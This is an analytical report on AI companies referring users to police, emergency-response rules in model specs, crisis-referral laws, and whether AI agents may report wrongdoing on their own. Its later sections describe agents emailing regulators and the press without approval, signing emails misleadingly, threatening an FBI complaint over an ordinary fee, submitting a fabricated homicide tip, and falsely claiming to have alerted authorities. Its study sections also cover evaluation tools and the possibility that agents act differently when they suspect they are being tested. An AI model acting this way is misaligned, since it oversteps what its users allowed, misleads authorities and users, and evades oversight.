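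### Anthropic's referrals in 2026

Goldman was talking about the San Francisco man who claimed in August to have bought an AR-15. The *Standard* obtained the police report. According to Common Dreams, the man had told Claude that he had Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "in his sights", and the company told officers that he "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic". It did not give them the chats. This kept more of his private life from the police, which privacy advocates usually want, but it also meant officers could not check whether he had threatened the whole staff or whether this was Anthropic's interpretation of what he wrote.

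Anthropic banned his account, and a spokesperson told the *Standard* that this was "our safeguards process working as intended". Prosecutors had not charged him when the site published its story on 4 September. The company had reason to be nervous. Brinsa notes that, days after the messages, a man who said that someone would kill an executive got as far as the company's lobby before guards stopped him.

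The Florida case moved faster and had much worse consequences for the user. According to the arrest report cited by Dellinger (2026) in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’*, the 30-year-old woman allegedly wrote at 5:10 on the morning of Saturday 26 September that she would attack the sheriff's office. At 1:07 the next morning she allegedly wrote "This is 100% last chance I'm done" and mentioned the new gun. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, writes that Anthropic judged the threat credible. By 30 September prosecutors had filed the charge, a second-degree felony punishable by up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $10,000.

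The second message could also have come from someone thinking of killing herself. That would also have been urgent, but the right response might have been to send a mental health crisis team.

Her explanation that she uses Claude like a diary may matter to the charge. TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary, then Anthropic reported an entry* (2026) points out that Florida's statute covers only threats sent in a way that lets another person view them. Prosecutors can argue that Anthropic's staff could view the messages, and did. The woman's lawyer can argue that a person writing in what she takes for a diary isn't threatening anybody. The US Supreme Court's ruling in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) may also help her, because it requires prosecutors to show that a speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as a threat. The court appointed a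 public defender and, according to Constantin, set her arraignment for 2 November. Press coverage stops before that date, so it is unclear how she pleaded or whether the case is still open.

A third referral concerned a man in his forties in Namyangju, near Seoul. On the afternoon of 24 November, annoyed by Claude's answers, he wrote that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters and send explosives by freight. 김 (2026), in *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?*, reports that the company immediately gave the message and his details to the FBI, which alerted the South Korean police. They traced him through his internet address, went to his flat at about eleven in the morning on 2 December with a tactical unit standing by, and found no explosives. He said he had been angry and had sworn at the AI as a joke.

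According to New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026), the police then closed the case. Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026), citing the *Korea Herald*, reports that the authorities were still considering whether he had committed an offence. Both could be right if the police ended the search for explosives but left the legal question open. The police visited eight days after the message, which would have given a man who really had posted a bomb plenty of time.

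Defenders of confidentiality would say the users in these three cases were venting to a machine, and two of the cases do look like false escalations. But a user's explanation after the police arrive is weak evidence, because a guilty person would also claim to have been joking. The absence of explosives in Namyangju is much better evidence. In Florida, the alleged mention of a gun makes the diary explanation harder to rely on.

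Two of the three threats were against Anthropic, so the company was judging the seriousness of threats to its own people. Any business would call the police about a bomb threat. Civil libertarians have more reason to object if a company starts treating its critics as threats. Common Dreams cites an *American Prospect* investigation that found Anthropic had advertised for an intelligence specialist to track threats "including geopolitical instability, terrorism, crime, activism". No reporting so far connects that job with the monitoring of Claude conversations.

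### Procedures that users cannot see

The public doesn't know how many other users Anthropic has reported. *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* (Downing, 2026) describes the Florida conversation as at least the third of its kind to reach police since August. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) quotes Downing's finding that Anthropic's report on government requests for the second half of 2025 lists no emergency requests from police and excludes referrals the company makes on its own initiative.

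Anthropic also describes its standard in different ways. The privacy policy in force since 10 September 2026 allows disclosure to prevent "serious harm to any person or to property". The report on government requests refers to danger of death or serious physical injury to a person, and a support page that Dellinger quotes requires an emergency that may cause imminent physical harm or death. The texts' different purposes may explain some of the variation. Still, someone who read only the support page would not expect the company to report a threat to burn down an empty warehouse, although the privacy policy appears to allow it.

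Susan Ariel Aaronson of George Washington University and Michael Moreno, a former researcher there, examined the public statements of Anthropic, Baidu and Meta to see how the companies handle such cases. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published their paper, *AI Accomplices? How Three Chatbot Developers Approach Violent Content*, on 23 November 2026 as number 367 in a series. Brinsa, who discusses their work alongside his own complaint about missing thresholds, adds that Anthropic's policies do not explain what happens to the conversations that reviewers read and decide not to report. A study of public statements can show what companies fail to publish, but not whether their private procedures are careful.

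Keeping the threshold secret makes the chilling effect worse than it needs to be. Users who can't find out where the threshold is have to stay well below it, and those cautious enough to do so are unlikely to be dangerous.

### Altman's proposal for an AI privilege

In June 2025 Sam Altman wrote that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor, and that society might need an "AI privilege". A judge had recently ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs, including some that users had deleted, for a copyright case brought by the *New York Times*. A privilege is a rule of evidence that stops a court from forcing people to reveal certain conversations. It differs from a duty of confidentiality, which stops a lawyer or doctor from revealing them voluntarily.

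The best legal model for Altman's idea is *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), in which the US Supreme Court recognised a psychotherapy privilege in federal cases. The court reasoned that therapy depends on trust, and that without a privilege patients would not make the admissions that opposing lawyers hope to find, so courts would lose little evidence by recognising one. Justice Scalia dissented, pointing out that people also get comfort and advice from their mothers, and the law has no privilege for those conversations. Neither model fits a chatbot well, because the same chatbot can be used for both therapy and recipes.

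Prosecutors and litigants already want these records. The *Washington Post* found at least 12 American cases in two years in which chatbot conversations became evidence, according to 环球时报's *韩国男子与Claude聊天扬言炸Anthropic公司，惊动FBI* (2026). The same article describes a South Korean murder investigation in which the suspect's questions to ChatGPT about mixing drugs and alcohol helped police show intent. A privilege broad enough to keep such questions out of court would make some crimes harder to prove.

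American judges have not been eager to create a privilege for conversations with AI. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in February 2026 that a defendant's exchanges with Claude were not protected by lawyer-client privilege, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy let it share users' data with government authorities. A company that reserves a broader right to report its users therefore weakens their claim that the conversations were private.

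In a September 2025 post on teenagers, freedom and privacy, Altman wrote that the privilege should have exceptions. He said OpenAI's systems would look for serious misuse and might send threats to someone's life to human reviewers. His proposal would mostly restrain courts and governments and leave OpenAI free to make referrals. It could also help OpenAI keep chats out of lawsuits against itself, though a legislature could prevent that by giving the privilege to the user, as the law does with patients.

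### Exceptions in other professions

The usual reply to the case for confidentiality is that lawyers, doctors and therapists also promise it, but with exceptions. The American Bar Association's model rules let a lawyer reveal a client's secrets to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm. Even the court in *Jaffee* expected the therapy privilege to give way where only disclosure could avert a serious threat. The Catholic seal of confession is the best-known promise without an exception, and few people want to extend it to software. If patients still talk to therapists who may have to warn a victim, users will probably keep talking to chatbots with similar exceptions.

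This reply works against absolute secrecy, which hardly anyone defends when a killing is imminent, but it is less persuasive as a defence of scanning. A lawyer who breaks a confidence has heard it from the client and can ask what the client meant, and bar associations do not use software to scan every client's letters to lawyers. Therapists also commonly explain the limits of confidentiality at the start of treatment, while chatbot users have usually accepted a privacy policy without reading it.

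AI companies could copy more of these professional safeguards. If they published their thresholds, ideally with worked examples, users would know that they can safely write a murder plot for a novel but not a threat against a named person, even as a joke. Publishing the thresholds would help a careful attacker avoid certain words, but the people in the known cases were not careful. A clear statement might have stopped the man in Namyangju from typing his threat.

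Notice of a referral would matter most to people whom the police investigated and cleared. OpenAI already promises to tell users about a government request once a legal ban on doing so expires, and it could likewise tell them about a referral once the danger has passed. Canadian privacy law already requires something similar. An appeal could restore a banned account and require the company to tell the police that it had been wrong, though it could not undo a raid. If an independent body heard the appeals and published the results, outsiders would get their first estimate of how often companies report people by mistake.

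For people who object to the scanning itself, the only adequate protection is a service whose operator cannot read their conversations. Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, launched a chatbot called Lumo in 2025 that stores chats in a form the company cannot decrypt. People can also run downloadable models on their own computers. Wilkins doubts that reporting by one company can do much when users have so many other chatbots to choose from, and the people with the most to hide have the strongest reason to switch. If nobody monitors a service, no reviewer can call the police, and the intended victim's safety may depend on what the chatbot says to the user.

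## The view that the AI should urge and the user should decide

A chatbot can tell a user to call an ambulance without reviewers or a warrant, even on a service whose operator cannot read the conversation. People who favour urging want the AI to speak plainly about danger and then leave the decision to the user.

Their best argument is that the user can find out things the AI and its company can't. Suppose someone writes that her brother has taken too many of his pills and is asleep on the sofa. The AI doesn't know how many he took or whether he is breathing normally, but it can tell her to call an ambulance at once if she can't wake him or his breathing is slow, and to ring a poison line if he is awake and talking. She can check which applies, while an employee of the AI company who reads the same message an hour later has to guess.

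The other argument for letting the user decide is that the user has to live with the consequences. A woman who calls the police about her husband may have to live with him again after his release, and she may know from last time what that is like. The argument is strongest when the user is the person in danger. It is weaker for a witness, because if a tenant decides not to call about violence next door, it is the neighbour who gets hurt. It is weakest when the user is a danger to somebody else, because the intended victim then bears nearly all the risk of letting the user decide. So an AI that respects users' choices still has reason to press some users much harder than others.

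### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. It announced a new version, organised around five values, on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of the values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

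In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the new text on a user about to send an angry email. The model can point out what the user may later regret and help them think it over, but it must not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. The same reasoning applies to a call to the police.

OpenAI (2025) published an earlier version of the Spec, with detailed rules for emergencies, on 27 October 2025. Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to this version in philosophy and practice, though OpenAI may have changed particular passages since then. Under the 2025 rule on imminent harm, the model should act on its own initiative when it recognises a dangerous situation. It should admit that it lacks training, suggest precautions and keep to common-knowledge advice, without judging the user or prescribing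 a solution.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user is frightened because a stranger is outside the house late at night and won't leave. The approved reply lists immediate steps, starting with calling emergency services. OpenAI gives the label "Overstepping" to another reply, in which the model says it is contacting the police itself. The model should urge the user to call but must not make the call or pretend to.

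The gas leak example is less convincing. When a user reports a strong smell of gas in the kitchen, the approved reply says that they "might consider leaving the area immediately" and then consider contacting the emergency services or the gas provider. The rejected reply has the user open windows, unplug the stove and perhaps go down to the basement to find the main valve, which would keep them in the building longer. OpenAI was right to reject it, but "might consider" is too tentative when the house could explode, and a reply can say "leave now" while still letting the user decide.

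The 2025 text's rule on suicide barred the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm and required it always to advise immediate help for a user in imminent danger. The model also had to treat indirect hints as seriously as open statements when the context pointed to a real risk. This rule and the one on imminent harm were "root" rules, which neither users nor the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models could switch off. Under a separate default on mental health, which users could override, the model was to acknowledge the person's feelings, offer crisis resources where appropriate, and never diagnose or "change or quit the conversation".

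OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 in December 2025. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (OpenAI, 2025) puts teenagers' safety first, even where it conflicts with other goals, and has the model encourage them to turn to people they trust offline. If the risk is imminent, the model should urge them to contact emergency services or a crisis line. OpenAI also wants the model to take extra care when a teenager asks for help keeping unsafe behaviour secret, so it has less freedom to accept a fifteen-year-old's request not to tell anyone.

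Anthropic requires Claude to refer users to the emergency services when a life is at risk, whatever the business using Claude has instructed. Askell and colleagues otherwise let a business restrict Claude heavily. A shop may forbid its assistant to discuss emotionally difficult topics, and Claude should normally comply. But if a customer writes that she has taken an overdose, Claude still has to refer her to the emergency services, even if it can say nothing more.

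The constitution also limits how hard Claude may push. It forbids manipulating users against their own interests, for example through false urgency or by exploiting their emotions. Claude should also avoid needless warnings and unrequested moral lectures, and respect users' right to make decisions "within their own life and purview". This supports pressing harder when a tenant witnesses an assault in the next flat than when a woman is deciding whether to leave her husband, because the assault isn't within the tenant's purview in the same way that the decision to leave is within the woman's.

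These documents describe intended behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the company usually writes the Spec for where it expects its models to be within the next three months, and that its models do not yet fully follow it.

### Five degrees of response

Urging can be gentle or forceful, and much of the skill lies in choosing how forceful to be.

| Degree | What the AI does | When it fits |
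|---|---|---|
| Inform | Explains what an agency does or what the law covers | The user wants to understand, and nobody seems to be in danger |
| Offer | Gives a contact that the user may want | There may be a problem, but the facts are thin or the user is undecided |
| Recommend | Advises making contact and gives reasons | The problem is serious, but the user has days to act |
| Urge now | Opens with the call to make and leaves everything else for later | Someone could suffer serious harm within minutes or hours |
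| Pause other help | Sets the user's other request aside until the immediate danger has passed | Carrying on would add to the danger or delay the call |

How immediate the danger is usually affects the response most. The AI should also press harder if a weapon or other means of harm is within reach, or if the person at risk is a child or can't make the call themselves. It can ease off when the danger has passed or help is already on the way. If the user has good reason to fear that a call would make things worse, the AI should take that into account, especially when the user is the one in danger.

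When the AI is unsure of the facts, it should usually make its advice conditional before making it less firm. "If he is still in the building, call now" is as firm as an unconditional instruction but doesn't assume that he is there. The 2025 Spec, however, told models to wait in unclear cases when they were watching through a camera. In OpenAI's example, the model says nothing when a cook walks away from a lit stove, but speaks up once dark smoke rises from the pan.

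The last degree, refusing to help with anything until the user has called the police, takes the decision away from the user by coercion. It may also drive away someone who needs help for other reasons. It makes sense for the AI to stop discussing a recipe while the kitchen fills with gas. But if a woman has described a beating and decided against calling the police, the AI should still help her write to her landlord about changing the locks.

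### The degrees applied to five users

Suppose a woman has locked herself in the bathroom and types that her partner is trying to break down the door. The AI should urge her in its first sentence to call the emergency number, and keep the reply short enough to read while frightened. If she can't speak safely, it can tell her that many parts of the United States accept texts to 911, and that a silent caller on a British mobile can dial 999 and press 55 when prompted. If instead her partner had hit her last week and was now at work, the AI could recommend a domestic abuse service, explain what the police could do, and let her choose. If he came home during the conversation, the AI should again urge her to call immediately.

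At one in the morning, a tenant hears thuds through the wall and a woman screaming at someone to stop, then silence. He asks the AI whether it is any of his business. The AI should urge him to call the police at once from his own flat and tell him not to knock on the door. The woman may have gone silent because she is too badly hurt to shout. The sounds might come from a film, but he can judge that much better than the AI can, and the dispatcher can ask him about it. He should give the address and say exactly what he heard, without guessing at the rest.

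If the tenant had heard only raised voices last Tuesday, the AI could give him the number of a domestic abuse helpline that advises worried neighbours. A police visit days later might achieve little and could put some victims at greater risk. If he described a child's screams or talk of a knife, the AI should urge him most firmly to contact the authorities, even if he worried about being wrong.

Suppose an employee in accounts notices that her firm has paid the same supplier twice, into a bank account under her manager's surname. This may be fraud, or the supplier may be the manager's relative, known to the firm, who has already refunded the second payment. The AI should first tell her about possible innocent explanations and what she could check within her normal access. It can then suggest the firm's audit team or a confidential reporting line as ways to raise the matter without going through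 her manager.

She may also need a lawyer before she reports anything, because her protection against being sacked can depend on whom she tells. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act protects only whistleblowers who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects many employees of listed companies who complain internally. If an AI told her only to "raise it with compliance", she could end up without the Dodd-Frank protection.

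If the manager tells her to falsify the records, the AI should more firmly recommend that she get legal advice and report the matter to an outside body. If the invoices suggest that a clinic is giving patients diluted medicine, the AI should urge her to contact the health regulator that day. Even then, it should describe what she found as evidence of a possible offence, since a mistaken report would harm the manager.

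In a case from OpenAI's 2025 Spec, a man writes that he has lost his job and can't pay his rent, and asks where to buy a rope. The approved reply sets the shopping question aside, expresses concern and urges him to contact a professional or a crisis line if he might hurt himself. Sending him to a hardware shop with a few words of sympathy counts as a violation. If he answers that he is moving to his sister's and needs to tie a mattress to the roof of a car, the AI can accept that and help. If he says he already has a rope and means to use it tonight, the AI should press him to call emergency services and get someone to stay with him.

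Suppose a driver writes that his business partner has robbed him, that he has a gun in the car, and that he needs the partner's new address. The AI should refuse to find the address. It should urge him to pull over, get away from the gun, and call a crisis line or someone who can calm him down. It might briefly suggest that he call the police on himself, but he is unlikely to do it. If he had written only that he was furious and sometimes imagined hitting the man, the AI could talk it through with him and suggest someone to contact.

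### Laws that require the AI to refer users to help

Laws in California and New York already require some chatbot operators to refer users to crisis services, but neither law requires the operator to contact anyone on the user's behalf.

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "companion chatbots", which it defines as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs across repeated conversations. The definition is arguably broad enough to include a general assistant such as ChatGPT. An operator must have and publish a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include a notice referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts or talk of harming themselves. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, operators must also tell the state's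 Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many of these notices they sent.

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or expressions of self-harm, and must refer the user to a crisis service when they detect them. The state's attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. In both states, the referral duty is about users who may harm themselves, so a chatbot that said nothing useful to the tenant or the driver would not violate it.

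Canada's proposal is broader, but it is still a bill. Section 51 of Bill C-34 would require a chatbot service to step in when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm themselves or others. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* explains that the service would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to immediately available support that involves a human being. This is much closer to the fourth and fifth degrees of response than to a helpline number at the bottom of a reply.

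The bill treats police referrals separately. Section 58 would make companies disclose their criteria for escalating a case, and a new Digital Safety Commission would issue guidelines on when to notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police about content suggesting that someone may soon die or be seriously injured. If Parliament passes the bill, a Canadian user could see an urgent message telling them to get help while the company separately considers a referral. Users would need to know about the possible referral, or they may believe that the decision to involve the police is still theirs alone.

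### Alerts to a parent or a chosen contact

An alert to a family member or friend falls between urging and company referral. The company passes on a concern without waiting for the user to act, but it doesn't send the police to the user's door. A parent can also do things that a crisis line can't, such as lock up the medicine cabinet and sit with a teenager until morning.

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. A parent who links their account to their teenager's can receive a notification in what the company calls limited high-risk situations. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17, and promised further alerts about eating disorders.

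The *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American children's media group Common Sense Media, found that parents could not rely on these alerts. Testers wrote openly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parent account received an alert. Alerts came only for accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations. The Institute concluded that the alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is.

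This design may be sensible because a single dark message could be a song lyric or a dare, and parents who get false alarms will start to ignore them. But a teenager who mentions suicide for the first time tonight may not have weeks to wait. Parents who have heard nothing may also assume that all is well, and the Institute warns about this false confidence.

Alerting a parent can harm a teenager who is afraid of that parent. Lior's suggestion that users name an emergency contact in advance would reduce this risk, because users would pick someone they trust and consent while calm. For the same reason, it would suit adults better than parental alerts. Users should be able to change the contact at any time, since a husband they once trusted may become the danger. The alert should include local emergency and crisis numbers so that the contact knows what to do, even at night.

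### What chatbots do in tests

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, after the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts, ChatGPT responses to distress that fell short of its standard dropped by 65 to 80 per cent. This relative drop doesn't show how many such responses remain.

The Institute's staff put more than 4,000 prompts to ChatGPT, running the same set before and after the launch of the teen version. After the launch, ChatGPT still missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers thought it should have made across several mental health conditions. It also scored below the 95 per cent pass mark on three of the five severe harms that the Institute treats as red lines. Other clinicians might disagree with the testers about which referrals were warranted, but borderline cases alone are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

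The same assessment found a weakness in the rules for teenagers. OpenAI tries to estimate users' ages, but over many days the test accounts registered as adults never switched to the teen version, even after the testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. The Youth AI Safety Institute takes money from the industry, including makers of products it tests, though it says it has full editorial independence.

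A chatbot can also fail more dangerously by claiming that it has called for help. The Stochastic Parrot's *The Emergency Protocol* (2026) describes a test in which 23 models each answered three emergency prompts three times. In all three of its answers to a person who could not speak, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick said it was alerting the authorities. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite said help was on the way. Neither could call anyone, and a user who believed them might stop trying to reach the police.

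Nineteen of the 23 models said in every answer that they couldn't make a call. The site is largely automated and used Claude Opus 5 as its judge, so its ranking of the models deserves little weight, especially where it favours other Claude models. But anybody can read a reply and see whether it falsely promises rescue.

### When the user is the danger

A determined attacker will ignore urging, which is the most obvious objection to it and the best reason to keep company referral for serious threats. The objection is less persuasive for people who haven't made up their minds. The driver with the gun may be looking for a reason to turn round, and the AI is talking to him now, while a referral may take hours or days to reach an officer. The AI can also refuse to make the attack easier. Nobody can count the attacks that conversations like this have prevented.

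Chatbots have a poor record even at refusing to help with violence. In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published a test it ran with CNN. Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and asked ten popular chatbots for help in 18 scenarios involving violent attacks, half set in the United States and half in Ireland. Eight of the ten usually helped, and only Claude reliably tried to talk the user out of violence.

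OpenAI called the test's method flawed and misleading. A critic could fairly object to counting a public address as help with an attack, since anyone can look one up. But unlike a search engine, a chatbot that has just read a boy's thoughts about shooting his classmates has a reason to withhold a map of the school. The test mostly measured whether chatbots assisted or discouraged an attacker, so it is weaker evidence on whether they can steer an attacker towards help.

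In the 2025 Spec's example, a user writes "I want to shoot someone", and the reply that OpenAI approves suggests talking to someone they trust or seeking professional support. That may suit a person who is venting. If the user means it, the AI should also ask, as a crisis worker would, whether they have a gun with them and whether anyone is in danger right now. The Spec told models not to decide whether to refuse a request by questioning users about their intent, but questions about immediate safety have a different purpose.

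### When the hotline message gets in the way

People who were finding the conversation helpful have a different complaint. A widower might write at midnight that he doesn't see the point of the house without his wife. He may want to talk about her for an hour. If the chatbot replies with a helpline number and a line about not being a therapist, he may reasonably conclude that it is trying to get rid of him, and close the window.

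Both companies recognise this problem. Askell and colleagues give the rule "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics" as an example of bad training. They worry that a model taught to follow it even when it doesn't help the person could come to see itself as caring more about "covering myself" than about the user. This is the chatbot's version of defensive reporting. OpenAI's 2025 Spec marks as a violation a reply to a suicidal user that opens by saying the model is not a therapist and then gives a helpline number. The approved reply responds to what the person said before giving the same helpline, and it also offers emergency services.

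The AI should usually give the contact details and keep talking. It can ask the widower directly whether he is thinking of killing himself. If he says no, it needn't repeat the number in every reply. If he says yes, it can explain what happens when someone calls a crisis line, which may matter more to him than the number, and stay in the conversation while he decides whether to call.

The Canadian bill could make this harder. A brief interruption that connects him to a trained person would be better than anything a chatbot can offer. But if companies comply by ending the conversation and displaying a phone number, he could be left alone on hold. The 2025 Spec's instruction never to quit the conversation would rule that out, so a company that followed it would need a form of interruption that satisfies both the Spec and the bill.

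California's reporting rule creates a milder version of the same pressure, because it counts the notices a company sends without tracking whether anyone used them. The Institute's figure for missed referrals is similarly limited, since a chatbot that put a helpline number under every answer would miss none. A better test would also count needless referrals and the users who stopped writing after receiving one.

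## Whether an AI agent may report on its own

Urging a user to contact the authorities only works if somebody is reading the AI's messages. An agent may work through a company's files for hours while nobody watches, and the person who gave it the job may be the one breaking the law. If the agent finds evidence of a serious crime, it could contact an authority itself.

### How an agent comes to report

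An agent works in a loop. Software gives the model a task, standing instructions called a system prompt, and a list of tools. At each step, the model writes either ordinary text or a tool call, such as an instruction to send an email. The software carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next step. An email goes out as soon as the model writes it, unless the business has built in a pause for approval.

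To report someone, an agent first has to come across something that looks like wrongdoing, usually during routine work. It also needs a tool for contacting outsiders, and it has to put preventing the harm above finishing the task and the wishes of the people it works for. Training a model to care about people's safety can have this effect, and so can a system prompt that tells it to follow its conscience. Removing the email tool would prevent most reports, but it would also leave the agent of little use in an office.

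### A drug trial, a vending machine and a murder

Anthropic described such a report in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a document explaining how the company tested the model. Testers made Opus 4 an information assistant at a fictional pharmaceutical company. When a simulated employee asked it a loosely related question, it found evidence in the files that executives planned to hide 55 serious adverse events from the FDA, the American drug regulator. Before the user could step in, it emailed the FDA and the health department's inspector general, copying the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower address and the news organisation ProPublica.

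The email was good in that it gave the true number of adverse events as 142, compared with the 87 the executives meant to report, listed the supporting documents, and warned that the company would destroy the original data on 14 November. But the model also offered to testify and signed itself "AI Assistant, Clinical Data Analyst", a signature that could have led an official to think an employee had written the email. No regulator received it, because the company and its files existed only in the test.

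The system prompt had encouraged this behaviour with the instruction to "act boldly in service of your values", even against routine procedures. Anthropic saw similar but milder actions with subtler prompts. It called such whistleblowing "perhaps appropriate in principle" but warned that it could go wrong if the agent had incomplete or misleading information.

An AI agent can try to contact the authorities because of its own mistakes, as one did in a simulated vending-machine business. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each model $500 and a machine to stock, charged it $2 a day, and had it order goods by email. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than every other model and the one person who tried the task. In the shortest of its five runs, however, it treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, so it had nothing to put in the machine. It also mistakenly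 counted ten days without sales as failure under the rules. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, sent an urgent message to an executive team, and declared the business closed. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it tried to contact the FBI.

CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* quotes the draft complaint, which alleged "an ongoing automated cyber financial crime", and reports that the emails were never sent. The fee was an ordinary running cost that the agent had been paying since the first day. A manager could have explained this in one sentence, but the simulation had no manager, only an automatic reminder to carry on.

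In July 2026 an agent did submit a false report on a police website. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this as one of several cases in which Claude submitted forms, exploited software flaws or got round restrictions. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it might have information because it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" on the street named on the page.

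Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that there was no description on the site. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to fill in forms. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the site's records marked the tip as spam and nobody forwarded it to the police, who first heard of it when Anthropic told them on 7 October, more than eleven weeks later. The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it is sure that its monitoring can catch such behaviour.

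In the Philadelphia case, the model could complete its task by filling in a police tip form. It had found no evidence of anything, and nothing suggests that it was trying to prevent harm, so the tip wasn't whistleblowing. A rule against whistleblowing would therefore not have been enough to stop it. The agent needed a rule against making things up, and a requirement to get a person's approval before submitting anything to an authority.

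### What makes agents report more often

Soon after the Opus 4 system card came out, the software developer Theo Browne built a test called SnitchBench to see whether other companies' models would do the same. He showed each model evidence of faked drug-trial results at an invented healthcare company, varying the tools it had and whether the prompt told it to act boldly. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) reports in *Recreating Theo’s SnitchBench with LLM* that the government was contacted 77.8 per cent of the time in the scenario with bold instructions, email and logs. When Willison ran the test on the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, it tried to tip off the press as well as the authorities, so the behaviour was not peculiar to Claude.

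In July 2025 Browne said that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, would always email the authorities if it suspected wrongdoing. Neowin's *Grok 4 will always snitch on you and email the feds* also repeats Browne's joke about a Tesla that calls the police when its driver goes one mile an hour over the speed limit. The fraud in SnitchBench is blatant and could kill people, so the test doesn't show that Grok 4 would report such a minor offence.

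*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025) is a broader study by Agrawal, Xiao, Bergman and colleagues. They staged many kinds of misconduct, gave agents ordinary work to do, and counted how often the agents told outsiders without the user's instruction or knowledge. The rate varied widely between model families. It rose substantially when the system prompt nudged the agent to act morally, and fell when the assigned task was more complex. Giving the agent more tools and a detailed workflow also lowered the rate, because the agent then had obvious things to do other than report.

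Radical Compliance's *Uh-Oh*, a commentary for corporate compliance staff, asks why Claude didn't use the drug company's internal hotline in the Opus 4 test, since any real company of that size would have one. The testers may not have given it one, or the model may have concluded that management couldn't be trusted. Agrawal and colleagues' findings make the first explanation more plausible. If so, some of the alarming test results come from agents that had to choose between emailing a regulator and carrying on as if nothing had happened.

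AI models deciding whether to report wrongdoing seem to give too little weight to the severity of the harm, which ought to matter most. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and plays the user to test another. In Anthropic's trial of 14 leading models, whether they reported wrongdoing depended heavily on how much autonomy they had and whether the organisation's leaders were complicit. Some models tried to report companies for conduct that the scenario made plainly harmless, such as pouring clean water into the sea or putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suggested that the models were following the cues of a familiar story more than weighing the harm. A scenario with secret memos and a guilty boss resembles a whistleblower story even when the conduct is harmless.

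A business cannot use any of these rates to estimate how often its own agent would report someone. For the Opus 4 system card, Anthropic searched 414 automated test conversations for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested. It found 58 by Opus 4, 45 by Claude Sonnet 3.7, 42 by Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 36 by Claude Sonnet 4. These figures include actions other than reports, and the company said scores from these tests depend on its largely arbitrary choice of scenarios. The scores are better for comparing models. Agents may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, though Agrawal and colleagues found less evidence of this suspicion in their scenarios than in comparable earlier work.

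These models are also old by now. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic judged the tested behaviour of Claude Mythos 5 roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's, but a hospital or a bank can't learn from an overall verdict like this how likely the model is to email a regulator. Newer models still misjudge such situations. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe four kinds of failure in leading models working as agents, including assisting fraud and coaching whistleblowers. A developer that trains a model only to stop contacting outsiders could make it more likely to assist fraud.

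### The rules at Anthropic and OpenAI

In Anthropic's constitution, Askell and colleagues accept that an AI could in principle be justified in reporting severe human misconduct to an outside body without permission, once it had exhausted its other options. For now, though, they want Claude to treat this as essentially ruled out, because its judgement isn't good enough yet, mistakes could do serious harm, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. They admit that this departs from what they would expect of an exemplary human professional, who might sometimes have to go to a regulator.

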